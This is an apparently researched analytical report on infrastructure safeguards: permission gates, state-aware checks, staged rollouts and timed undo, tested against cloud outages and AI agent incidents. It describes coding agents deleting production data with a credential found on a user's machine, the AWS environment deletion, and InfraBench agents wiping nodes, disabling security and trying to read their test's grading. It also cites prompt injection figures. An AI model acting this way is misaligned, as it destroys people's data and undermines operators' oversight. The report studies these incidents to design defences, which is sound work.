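PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with the cloud host Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and the backups of its storage volume. The *Railway API* page in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, dates the incident to 24 April.

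Railway describes the incident in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a token (a credential that lets a program act for an account) on the user's computer. It used the token to send one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give the company instructions. The request identified one storage volume by a string of characters and asked for it to be deleted. Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any authenticated program.

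Two of Railway's safeguards didn't apply. The company offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but this one gave access to the whole account. Railway also kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it deleted them immediately when the request came through the API. The same request made the backups look unavailable, so Crane believed they were gone. Railway had other copies elsewhere and recovered all the data.

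A type check would have passed the request, because the volume existed and its identifier was in the right format. A limit on quantity would also have passed it, because the request deleted only one volume. A rule that an agent may delete only what belongs to the environment it is working in would have stopped the request. To enforce that rule, the gate would need its own list of which volumes are in production. Railway already offered tokens that enforced almost the same limit, so the grade is "stopped by policy" on both readings.

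That grade assumes the request would have gone through the gate. The agent used a credential it found on the computer, so a gate that controlled only the agent's usual tools would not have received the request. Railway's newer connection service offers only a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab claims that an agent using it can't "go rogue" for that reason. The restriction protects customers only if their agents have no other access to Railway, and even then an agent could use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

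### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The third incident has two conflicting accounts and no public postmortem. It interrupted Cost Explorer, an AWS service that shows customers their spending, for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes in mid-December, and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one source as saying that the engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

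Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It says that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers contacted it about the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the newspaper's report of a second such outage entirely false. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes a fuller reply, in which Amazon says that Kiro by default requests authorization before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected".

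These accounts disagree more about blame than about what happened. Amazon's statement doesn't describe the change or deny that Kiro made it. The accounts could both be true if the agent tried to delete the environment and an overly broad permission allowed it. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a summary of a report in The Verge, supports this explanation. It says Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions.

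The strict grade is "cannot tell", because no published account from the operator describes the change. The generous grade is "stopped by policy", because Amazon's explanation implies that the correct permissions would have prevented the interruption. The failure was probably what Bilal and colleagues call a checker defect. A new gate that read the same misconfigured role would also have allowed the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

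| Incident | Safeguard already in place | Strict grade | Generous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection available but turned off | Stopped by policy | Stopped by policy |
| PocketOS | Delayed deletion on the website, but not in the API | Stopped by policy | Stopped by policy |
| AWS Cost Explorer | Authorization by default, but a role with too much access | Cannot tell | Stopped by policy |

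On the strict reading, a gate would have stopped two of these three incidents but only one of the 21 cloud outages. The agents' mistakes resemble the deletions at Atlassian and Cloudflare, where the error was visible in the list of targets. None of the three agent incidents is known to have involved a hidden bug or a capacity shortage.

Three incidents chosen because they are famous can't show that agents usually fail this way. An agent that deletes a database makes a good news story, but if an agent proposed a valid setting that triggered a hidden bug, the operator might describe the result as a software fault and mention the agent only in passing. Collections of agent incidents could therefore miss many well-formed but wrong changes.

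### What the catalogues contain

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They judged whether a good harness would have prevented each one. A harness is the software that connects a model to the world and controls what it can do. They concluded that a good harness would have fully prevented 40 incidents and partly mitigated 11. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI, CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals. They also mark one case as disputed.

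The paper's harness has several layers: input cleaning, tool permission gates, output filters, sandboxes that isolate running programs, and monitors that follow an agent's actions. A propose-verify-execute gate corresponds roughly to the permission gates. The paper doesn't report how many of the 40 incidents depend on that layer, and the coding of individual incidents is in supplementary files.

The nearest figure comes from the same paper's separate audit of 32 cases in which an AI system reported success although the result was wrong or harmful. Ng and colleagues identified the evidence that would have exposed each false report. Five cases (16%) required human approval, while others required a check of citations, a log or a test run. This figure can't replace the missing number, because the audit is about when to reject a claim that a task is complete, whereas preventing a deletion requires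 a check before the agent acts.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled a larger catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry*, with 487 records of events made public from 2022 to September 2026. They started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Each record needs a source and a supporting quotation. The registry distinguishes realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrations of what could happen.

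| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Researcher's or vendor's disclosure of a weakness | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| Total | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The 38% therefore mostly reflects how many disclosures and demonstrations the catalogue includes, not the chance that an agent will cause harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself, 24% involved realized harm, but that share rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources.

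Within those 336 registry records, realized harm occurred in 8% of cases where the system needed approval for important actions and 54% of cases where it was fully autonomous. This difference is weak evidence for gates because 23 of the 25 records with approval came from disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve realized harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue so that each group had the same mix of sources, the shares were 41% and 45%. They warn that even the adjusted figures can't show an effect, because so few of the records with approval come from actual use.

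The registry can't show how well safeguards work either. In 390 of the 487 records (80%), the sources don't report what happened with any controls, and people seldom publicise a control that worked. Kumar and colleagues rule out using their data to estimate failure rates or the effectiveness of controls. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents a third catalogue. AI agents searched for reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared each with the most detailed source they could open. Of 253 incidents, 76 needed a correction and two contradicted their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television programme, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents that they couldn't verify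 or that didn't result from an agent's choice of action, which left 199.

Only 72 of the 199 cases caused harm in practice, and 62 of those had no attacker. The agent was usually doing its task when it missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Prompt injection accounted for only two of the 72 harmful incidents.

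The proportions differ in Kumar and colleagues' registry, where 81 of the 336 records in the main group involved realized harm and only 34 of those 81 were failures without an attacker. Part of the difference probably comes from inclusion rules, because Wang and colleagues exclude agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and count reports of attack campaigns separately. Both catalogues show that agents can do considerable harm without an attacker, but the share of such cases depends on which attacks a catalogue includes.

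For a gate, the causes of the 72 incidents matter more than their number:

| Cause | Incidents | What a gate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 23 | A list of which targets the task may affect |
| Unchecked authority | 21 | A limit or an approval for actions with large effects |
| Goal overreach | 10 | Control of every path out of the agent's assigned area |
| Instruction disregard | 7 | The user's instruction as a written rule |

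The first two causes account for 44 of the 72 incidents (61%), but this is not the share that a gate would prevent. In one incident, an agent reorganised a user's documents, some of which were only placeholders for files stored online. It copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Because the user had asked for the reorganisation, a permission rule could have allowed every step, and only a check of the files' contents would have revealed the danger. In another incident, an agent confused the units and made a cryptocurrency transfer worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, which a simple spending limit would have stopped.

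The labels are also uncertain. A second model labelled the 72 incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same cause in 55 of them. "Unchecked authority" means that the agent acted without a confirmation or limit that a human process would require, so applying the label comes close to assuming that such a check would have helped.

Only two of the 199 incidents belong to cloud operations. Coding agents account for 67, and others involve mailboxes, browsers and digital wallets. The catalogue therefore contains very little about agents that run large production systems. Wang and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the cloud versions of the Terraform and Kiro deletions, because the reports don't describe what led up to the commands.

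### Why 77% and 5% don't compare

The 95% interval for 40 of 52 is 64–86%. For cloud outages, where a gate would have stopped only one on the strict reading, the interval is 1–23%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but differences in what the researchers counted can explain it.

Ng and colleagues count an incident as preventable if any layer of the harness would have stopped it. Output filters might have stopped Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down within a day of its 2016 launch, but a check on infrastructure changes would have had nothing to examine. The gate alone might therefore have stopped far fewer than the 40 incidents, and we can't tell how many from the paper's total.

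The cloud count also includes outages that no software check could have prevented, such as those caused by drone strikes and a faulty power cable. The survey starts from incidents in which an AI system did something wrong, so a control on AI systems is more likely to help. A fairer comparison would use only the eight cloud outages known to have begun with a change, of which a gate would have stopped six (75%) on the generous reading. The similarity to the survey's 77% is a coincidence, because the 75% covers type and policy checks on infrastructure, while the 77% covers every layer of a harness on very different incidents.

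The standards of evidence also differ. On the strict reading, almost half of the cloud outages are graded "cannot tell", whereas Ng and colleagues gave all 52 incidents a verdict from the public record, including the disputed one. They asked whether a working safeguard could have prevented the harm, which is closer to the generous reading and equally prone to hindsight bias. They were also arguing that harnesses deserve more attention, and they describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern without claiming to prove the cause of each incident.

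The large cloud operators had many safeguards before their outages, like Company B with its validator, but some victims of agents were closer to Company A, which had none. Grigorev had no working protection against deletion, and 21 of the 72 harmful incidents in the catalogue by Wang and colleagues involved unrestricted authority. The number of victims with no checks at all is unknown because the sources rarely mention controls.

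### How much a gate adds to existing safeguards

A gate would have helped a great deal at DataTalks.Club, where one basic rule would have stopped a mistaken command from destroying the whole platform. Railway already had most of the necessary rules but had not applied them to its API. At AWS, another check based on the same role would have added nothing, and a gate would have helped only if it had given the agent its own, narrower permissions.

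The benefit of a gate therefore depends on whether existing safeguards cover the path the agent uses. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful changes, 60 of which break a rule that a gate would enforce. The company's website already has a check that would stop 50 of those 60. Adding a gate prevents only 10 more changes if the agents work through the website, but all 60 if they call the API directly, because those calls bypass the website's check.

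Safeguards that make recovery easier reduce the benefit of a gate, even if it stops just as many changes. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers now had 48 hours to reverse a deletion made through the API. As with Atlassian's delayed deletion, a gate that stopped a repeat of the PocketOS request would prevent an interruption instead of a possible permanent loss, as long as somebody noticed the deletion in time. Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews each plan and runs the commands himself, so a gate would mainly be a second check on his review.

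Existing safeguards can also become weaker when an agent takes over a person's work. Abdelwahab points out that someone who types a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent acts on an interpretation of its task that can drift. An employee with too much access could have deleted the same environment, as Amazon rightly says, but might hold that access for years without considering deletion as a way to fix a small problem. The employee's judgement is an unwritten safeguard, and an agent given the same permissions may lack it.

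A large operator could therefore gain more from a gate on its agents than its past outages suggest, if the gate gives the agents less access than the employees whose work they do. Most of that gain would come from preventing deletions and other actions outside the task. A change like Cloudflare's database permission update in November 2025 would still pass the gate, because it was part of the task and within the engineers' authority.

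## How much more deeper checks and staged execution catch

A gate that examines only the request would have allowed both Cloudflare's database permission change and the withdrawal at Site B. Stronger safeguards either predict what a change will do to the system or apply it to a small part first and measure the result. Ng and colleagues used incident reports to judge what a full set of safeguards would have prevented. Other researchers have tested such safeguards under controlled conditions, and large operators have described what happened when they used them.

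### What a check gains from knowing the system

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measures how much better a check on office email and file sharing works when it has facts that the request doesn't contain. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names, but one is a headcount plan that only HR and managers may see. The request is valid and the user may share files, so the agent sees no sign of the problem.

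Wu and Gong wrote 120 cases, half with a hidden violation and half harmless, and gave each one to five models. Human reviewers read the 600 resulting records and found 304 violations. A simple check that searched the visible content for warning signs, such as sums of money or the word "salary", caught 122 of them (40%). Wu and Gong's own system, Sentinel, caught 267 (88%). The simple check and Sentinel each raised five false alarms.

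Sentinel keeps a map of the company's people, documents, projects and groups, and handles each action in four steps:

1. It translates the action into changes to the map, such as "data from the headcount plan flows to the new engineer".
2. It applies these changes to a temporary copy of the map.
3. It tests the copy against seven rules, for example that internal data must not reach someone outside the company.
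4. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Sentinel also records which documents the agent has read. If an agent reads an internal financial report and then emails a "combined summary" to a partner company, Sentinel blocks the email, even though reading the report was harmless.

With a map of links and routes, the same procedure could have saved Site B. The temporary copy, without the two routes, would have had no path to the internet. But this works only if the map shows that the new provider's link is down. Wu and Gong express the limit as follows:

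share of violations caught ≤ share for which the map holds every necessary fact

In tests with 10% of the people and documents deleted from the map at random, Sentinel caught an average of 86.8% of the violations it had caught with a complete map. With half deleted, it caught 51.6%. The effect varied widely depending on what was missing. Removing a single well-connected outside contact reduced detections by 23.3%, while removing some others had no effect. False alarms stayed at zero throughout, so an operator with an incomplete map would get no warning that the check was missing violations.

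These results support state-aware checks less directly than the jump from 40% to 88% suggests. The simple check was deliberately basic, and Wu and Gong wrote the cases, the map and the rules themselves. Much of the improvement came from one label recording whether a person or document was internal or external. Without it, Sentinel caught only 40% of the violations it had caught before. A gate could keep that label in its own list, so many of these violations would count as "stopped by policy" under the grading rules for outages. A company's list of outside contacts also changes much more slowly than the state of a network link.

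Running the software's own tests can take the place of a map. These tests normally use fixed example values. In 2019, Xu and Legunsen replaced them with the values about to go into production and ran the tests again. They tried this on 45 latent misconfigurations from four open-source systems. A latent misconfiguration causes no trouble until the program reaches the code that uses it. Existing tests detected 43 of them unchanged, and the other two after changes to the test code. For the security key file, the test tried to open a connection with the real key, which checked every constraint at once.

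The researchers already knew about all 45 faults, so the result shows that such tests can detect this kind of mistake, but not how many unknown ones they would find. Some existing tests also work only with their original values and would reject a good setting. A year later, Sun and colleagues developed the idea into a method for testing each configuration change together with the code it affects. The method hasn't replaced trials on live machines. In the 2026 interview with Meta's engineers, one still describes catching more faults before deployment as something for the future.

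### Fixed rules, judging models and final results

Another way to go beyond written rules is to have a second language model judge each action. This model can read the whole conversation, so it might catch a valid request that isn't what the user wanted. *NOMOS* compares such a verifier with a fixed gate of ten rules on 50 simulated airline customer service tasks that an agent attempted five times each.

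| Safeguard | Tasks completed | Tasks completed in all five attempts | Average time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 20.0% | 20.1 s |
| Fixed gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 21.3 s |
| Language-model verifier | 47.2% | 38.0% | 37.1 s |

The differences in task success between the gate and the verifier could be due to chance. The 95% interval for the first difference runs from 5.6 points in the gate's favour to 4.8 points in the verifier's, so either could still have a modest advantage. The verifier needed 347 model calls for the 250 attempts. It also depended on a good model. With one that ran locally, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16.0%.

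Both safeguards used a policy already written for these tasks. The verifier would have had no advantage at Site B, where neither the request nor the conversation contained the fact that mattered.

One could also check the system after the agent finishes, instead of checking its commands. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. The tasks included removing a crashed node from a database cluster and setting up a storage cluster. Checks of whether the system worked passed 91.5% of the time, and checks of whether the repair would last, for example after a restart, passed 80.9%. Checks for leftovers passed only 38.9% of the time, although just two tasks included such checks.

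A health measurement taken right after a change would therefore miss some faulty repairs. It would also miss dangerous steps that led to a good result. Some agents deleted a live copy of a database's data or wiped a node to make it rejoin its cluster. Others turned off a security system across a seven-node deployment because one of its profiles was faulty. A language model reviewed 16,511 recorded commands and flagged 27, but 22 of these were attempts to inspect the test's own grading. Only five were hazardous, but that count doesn't give a reliable rate, because logs were missing for some attempts and the researchers kept no full record of the commands that the review had cleared.

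A more common mistake was to open a damaged database to look at it before copying its log of recent changes. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations did this. Opening the database can trigger a cleanup that discards those changes, which the repair needed. A gate that automatically allows all reading would let agents open the database this way, much as it might have allowed Facebook's command to assess capacity. Gao and colleagues examined the commands afterwards and didn't test whether a gate could have blocked them.

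### Staged changes at Meta

Meta has published the most detailed account of staged execution for configuration. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, written by one of its engineers, describes a system called AutoCanary, which handles each change as follows:

1. It looks up which services read the changed setting.
2. For each of those services, it finds a test plan that specifies which machines to use, how long to wait and which health measurements matter.
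3. It applies the change to the chosen machines and measures their health.
4. It lets the change continue only if every service passes.

The first step used to depend on lists that each service's owners wrote by hand. These lists quickly went out of date, partly because a service can read a setting through a shared library without its owners knowing. Meta now records which settings its millions of servers read. Whoever approved Cloudflare's permission change lacked this kind of information.

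According to the engineers interviewed by Meta, a short test runs for 10 to 15 minutes on a few machines and then for 10 minutes in a whole region. Slower rollouts take a couple of hours. Some services need that long to pick up a change. Others read certain settings only when they start, so they will pass any test that ends before they restart, even if the new value makes them crash. Meta forces some services to restart during the rollout for this reason, but the engineers still consider these settings among the riskiest and hardest to test.

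Health measurements are also noisy, and people who trust their own change tend to blame the noise and try again. Suppose a test blocks a harmful change 80% of the time. Someone who submits it up to three times gets it through with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and an agent could retry much faster than a person. To counter such retries, Meta compares the results of repeated attempts. It once prevented a major outage by warning an engineer whose change had caused a crash on every try.

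Meta reports that after it doubled the number of services covered by AutoCanary, configuration changes triggered a declining share of its large incidents. @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* (2024) adds that health checks across a whole data centre prevented several major incidents. Meta introduced other protections during the same period and gives no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the decline staging caused.

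Staging can also limit an outage without preventing it. One change that caused errors for Instagram users had reached four regions before engineers noticed that each region failed as the change arrived. They identified the change from that pattern and quickly reversed it.

On the strict reading, type and policy checks would have stopped one of the 21 outages, and five more were graded "needs system state". Perfect state-aware checks would raise the total from one to six (29%). In the sample of nine Azure outages, they would raise it from one to four (44%). These are upper limits, because the "needs system state" grade requires only that some model or test could have predicted the harm.

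Staged execution would probably have contained three of the five:

- **Google Cloud, June 2025:** The first region would have crashed at once, provided that Google had also stopped its database from copying the policy worldwide within seconds.
- **Cloudflare, November 2025:** The first servers to load the oversized file would have crashed.
- **Cloudflare, July 2025:** Measurements at the first few sites would probably have shown that the routes were missing.
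- **Azure Front Door:** The change had already passed a staged rollout before the servers crashed.
- **AWS, October 2025:** The failure came from a delay between two programs, and a trial of either plan would have gone well.

### What operators repaired

The repairs operators choose after an outage show which safeguards they thought were missing. The table groups the repairs announced for ten outages, excluding ordinary bug fixes. An outage can appear in more than one row.

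| Kind of repair | Outages that led to it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Staged execution | Asana (2025), Cloudflare (November and December 2025), Azure gateways (30 September 2026) | 4 |
| Limits on blast radius | AWS S3 (2017), Atlassian (2022), Cloudflare (February 2026) | 3 |
| Easier or more independent recovery | Atlassian (2022), Azure in Sweden (29 September 2026) | 2 |
| Protection against overload | Azure in Sweden, Azure gateways | 2 |
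| Stricter input validation | Cloudflare (February 2026) | 1 |
| Check of combined effect | AWS S3 (2017) | 1 |
| Closing a way around the checks | Azure Front Door (9 October 2025) | 1 |
| Unspecified validation | Azure West US (July 2026) | 1 |
| Automatic return to the last good configuration | None | 0 |

Ten outages are too few to give reliable percentages, and for several of them the table lists only one announced repair. Still, stricter input validation, the repair closest to a type check, appears only once. Staged execution and limits on blast radius are more common, and both work even when nobody foresaw the particular fault.

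The zero in the last row probably means operators already had this safeguard. The Azure gateways recovered their connections by loading a stored configuration. At Azure Front Door, the faulty configuration had become the "last known good" version, so restoring it would not have helped.

For the Azure West US outage, Petri's news article *Microsoft* reports only that Microsoft planned to improve its validation and change-management controls. That could mean checking the combined effect, limiting the number of devices, or both.

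Microsoft's reviews of its two September 2026 outages are much more specific. Microsoft lists 12 repairs. A gate could enforce one of them, a requirement that paused updates resume in stages. The others mostly concern health checks, capacity, throttling (limits on how many requests a system accepts), monitoring and instructions for engineers. None of the 12 is a type check or a rule about who may change what.

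The deeper repairs also take the longest. After the gateway outage, Microsoft immediately reversed the change that had slowed the control plane. It expected to have staged resumption ready in October, better health checks in March 2027, and better throttling in June 2027. An operator could add a quantity limit to a gate much sooner, even if it would prevent fewer outages.

### What the safeguards cost

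Staging slows down repairs as well as other changes. Meta's configuration system can reach every server in about five seconds, which is valuable when engineers need to turn off a faulty feature. A 25-minute test would remove most of that advantage. During the gateway outage, Microsoft engineers identified the change they needed to reverse at 23:55 UTC and began the rollback in one region at 01:15. The staged rollback took an hour, until 02:15, while customers were still affected. Microsoft had reason to be careful, because a faulty rollback in every region could have made the outage worse.

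An emergency route that skips the stages would save this time, but Cloudflare's December outage began with a change sent through such a route. A sensible compromise might be to let rollbacks to a recently used configuration skip some stages and require new configurations to go through all of them. A rollback could still fail if other parts of the system had changed since that configuration last ran.

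Each additional check also creates another opportunity for a false rejection. If a change must pass n independent checks, and check i allows a safe change with probability pᵢ, then:

chance that a safe change passes = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If 20 checks each allow 99% of safe changes, only 82% pass all of them. In an invented example from @Scale, three tests together allow 86% of safe changes, and adding three more lowers that to 23%. Most of the drop comes from one unreliable test, and skipping it raises the share to 76%.

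Meta finds unreliable tests by running each one on a change to a setting that no program reads. The change can't do any harm, so every failure is a false rejection. Meta then skips the worst tests until they improve. This cut the failure rate of individual tests to less than a third, but Meta also had one large incident that a skipped test might have caught.

*NOMOS* gives an example in which a stricter rule stopped attacks but sharply reduced how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. In simulated workplace chat tasks, one rule never fired because it read a field the tool didn't have. A repaired, broader version refused any target the user hadn't named. The number of attacks that got the agent to carry out a harmful action fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

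Replaying a rule over past work can reveal this kind of problem before the rule goes live. A policy for a telephone company required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The software that converted the policy into rules instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in recordings of successful work. An operator could likewise test a limit on deletions against a year of past changes.

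*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) covers six weeks of guardrail use in one person's repository of documents and scripts, which three AI agent tools edited every day. It records 118 failures. A guard that examined commands before they ran blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it. It also blocked all four attempts to overwrite the shared version history by force. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi doesn't report whether the other six deletions were harmful, so these counts show that the guard was active but not how many mistakes it missed.

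The same guard twice blocked harmless work because the text quoted a forbidden command. It also missed one dangerous command because an extra option came before the part it was meant to match. Both kinds of error occurred because the guard matched text without checking what the command would do. More precise matching could fix these cases, but a check that predicts the command's effect would also handle other wordings.

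Rules and maps also go out of date, and finding the outdated parts is hard. Stale documentation was the largest group of failures, 48 of the 118. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi asked AI models to find 47 known outdated statements. The best model found about half of them in a single run, and all nine runs across three models missed the same 12. Statements that contradicted another current file were much easier to find than those that could be detected only from the version history. A network map could have the same weakness if nobody compares it with the live network.

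Outdated facts can also cause false rejections. Wu and Gong's test didn't cover this because it removed facts without making any of them wrong. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old tasks, the computer's clock showed the current date, but the repository still listed the old deadlines. Agents had a rule to put off less important work when a deadline was close, so the main model declined 7 of its 30 tasks.

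Sometimes the safeguard itself causes the failure. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added automatic synchronisation to stop agents from editing old copies of files. The synchronisation then changed files while agents were working on them, which sometimes caused conflicts. The eventual fix was another safeguard, a lock that pauses synchronisation while an agent is active.

The Azure outage in Sweden shows the same effect on a larger scale. Cleared caches caused a surge of traffic, which used up the available network connections. Each instance of the affected service had to connect to the database to pass its health check. The database was healthy, but instances that couldn't connect to it failed the check and restarted automatically. This left fewer instances to handle the traffic, so more of them failed. Microsoft blames this loop for most of the outage's nearly six hours. Engineers removed the database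 from the health check at 15:40 UTC, and the service had recovered by 15:58.

One day later, the gateway outage exposed the opposite error, a health check that was too easy to pass. Microsoft's remedy was to loosen one check after the first outage and tighten another after the second. How strict a check should be depends on what it controls. A check that decides whether an update may continue should be strict, because a mistaken failure only causes a delay, but one that restarts servers should ignore problems that a restart can't fix.

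Even a correct health check uses resources. After a power loss at another Azure site, extra health checks during recovery added to the load on the system that manages each rack of servers. According to Microsoft, this slowed the recovery of machines that were already having problems.

### The Azure West US repair, redesigned

The outage of 23 July 2026 can show how these safeguards would work together. In the simplified network used earlier, path A runs through devices A1 and A2, and path B runs through B1 and B2. An engineer asks to repair A1, and faulty software expands the list to all four devices. A redesigned request could look like this:

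| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | withdraw routes before a repair |
| Device to repair | A1 |
| Devices affected | A1, A2, B1, B2 (added by software) |
| Must remain true | at least one path carries traffic in both directions |
| Order | one device at a time, with a ten-minute wait |
| Undo | each device restores its own routes after five minutes without confirmation |

The gate examines this final list, and the next table shows what each layer would have done with it as the only protection.

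| Layer | Result on 23 July | Fault it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Type check | Allows the request, since all four devices exist | Any wrong list of real devices |
| Comparison with the engineer's request | Refuses three devices that nobody asked for | An engineer who names the wrong device |
| Limit of two devices | Refuses four | A1 and B1, which together cut both paths |
| Check of combined effect | Refuses, since no path remains | A path that the map wrongly shows as working |
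| Test traffic over the remaining path | Refuses, since there is none | A path that works but is too small for peak traffic |
| Staged withdrawal | Stops after the third device | Harm that begins after the last measurement |
| Timed undo | Restores the routes within minutes | A device too badly damaged to run the undo |
| Separate recovery connection | Lets engineers reach the devices | A cause that nobody has found |

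When the gate compares the list of devices with the original request, it should allow some additions. The software expands the list because work on one device can affect its neighbours, so a gate that refused every addition would block many legitimate repairs. The gate could require a stated reason for each added device and send unexplained additions to a person.

The check of combined effect must also include work that is already under way. If two engineers separately ask to repair A1 and B1, each request leaves a working path, but carrying out both leaves none. This is the problem that He and Yu describe for two agents that each drain a server. Let D be the devices in the new request, O the devices already out of service, and P the devices in approved requests that haven't started. The gate should test this condition:

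a working path remains after removing D ∪ O ∪ P

Approvals must happen one at a time, or two requests could pass before either appears in P. The condition should also cover capacity. If each path normally runs at 60% of its capacity and path A goes out of service, path B has to carry 120% of its capacity, so the region stays connected but loses traffic. The gate could compare the expected peak traffic during the repair with the capacity of the remaining path.

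Staged withdrawal helps less here than it does with a faulty setting. Removing A1 takes path A out of use, but path B carries the traffic, so every measurement from outside looks healthy. Removing A2 changes nothing, and removing B1 then disconnects the data centre completely. Because of this redundancy, the first two stages would have falsely reassured engineers. The stages would still have given them 20 minutes to notice that the work had spread to devices nobody meant to repair. Staging would also have made the cause easier to find, because the connection would have failed just as a particular device withdrew its routes.

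The measurements have to come from outside the region. A stage that measured only the physical links and the connections between routers would have passed on 23 July, and the withdrawal would have continued to B2.

The rollback failed because it needed the connection that the change had cut, and the timed undo removes that dependency. In the redesign, each device stores its old routes and restores them unless it receives a confirmation originating outside the region. When B1 withdraws its routes, no confirmation can arrive, so B1 restores them after five minutes. The network fault would have lasted a little over five minutes instead of three hours and 42 minutes.

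With this safeguard, if a confirmation gets lost during a normal repair, a device might attract traffic again while a technician has its fibre unplugged. The device should therefore test its link before it restores a route. That test would have passed on 23 July because the links were physically sound.

A latent defect could still get past all of these safeguards. Suppose path B has enough rated capacity, but the software on B1 has a bug that appears only under a load it has never carried. An engineer repairs A1 early in the morning, and the list of devices is correct. The map, the test traffic and the measurements all show a healthy path, so the confirmation arrives and the timed undo switches off. B1 fails at the afternoon peak, when no change is waiting for approval. Engineers could then use the separate connection to put path A back into service, as long as the repair has finished.
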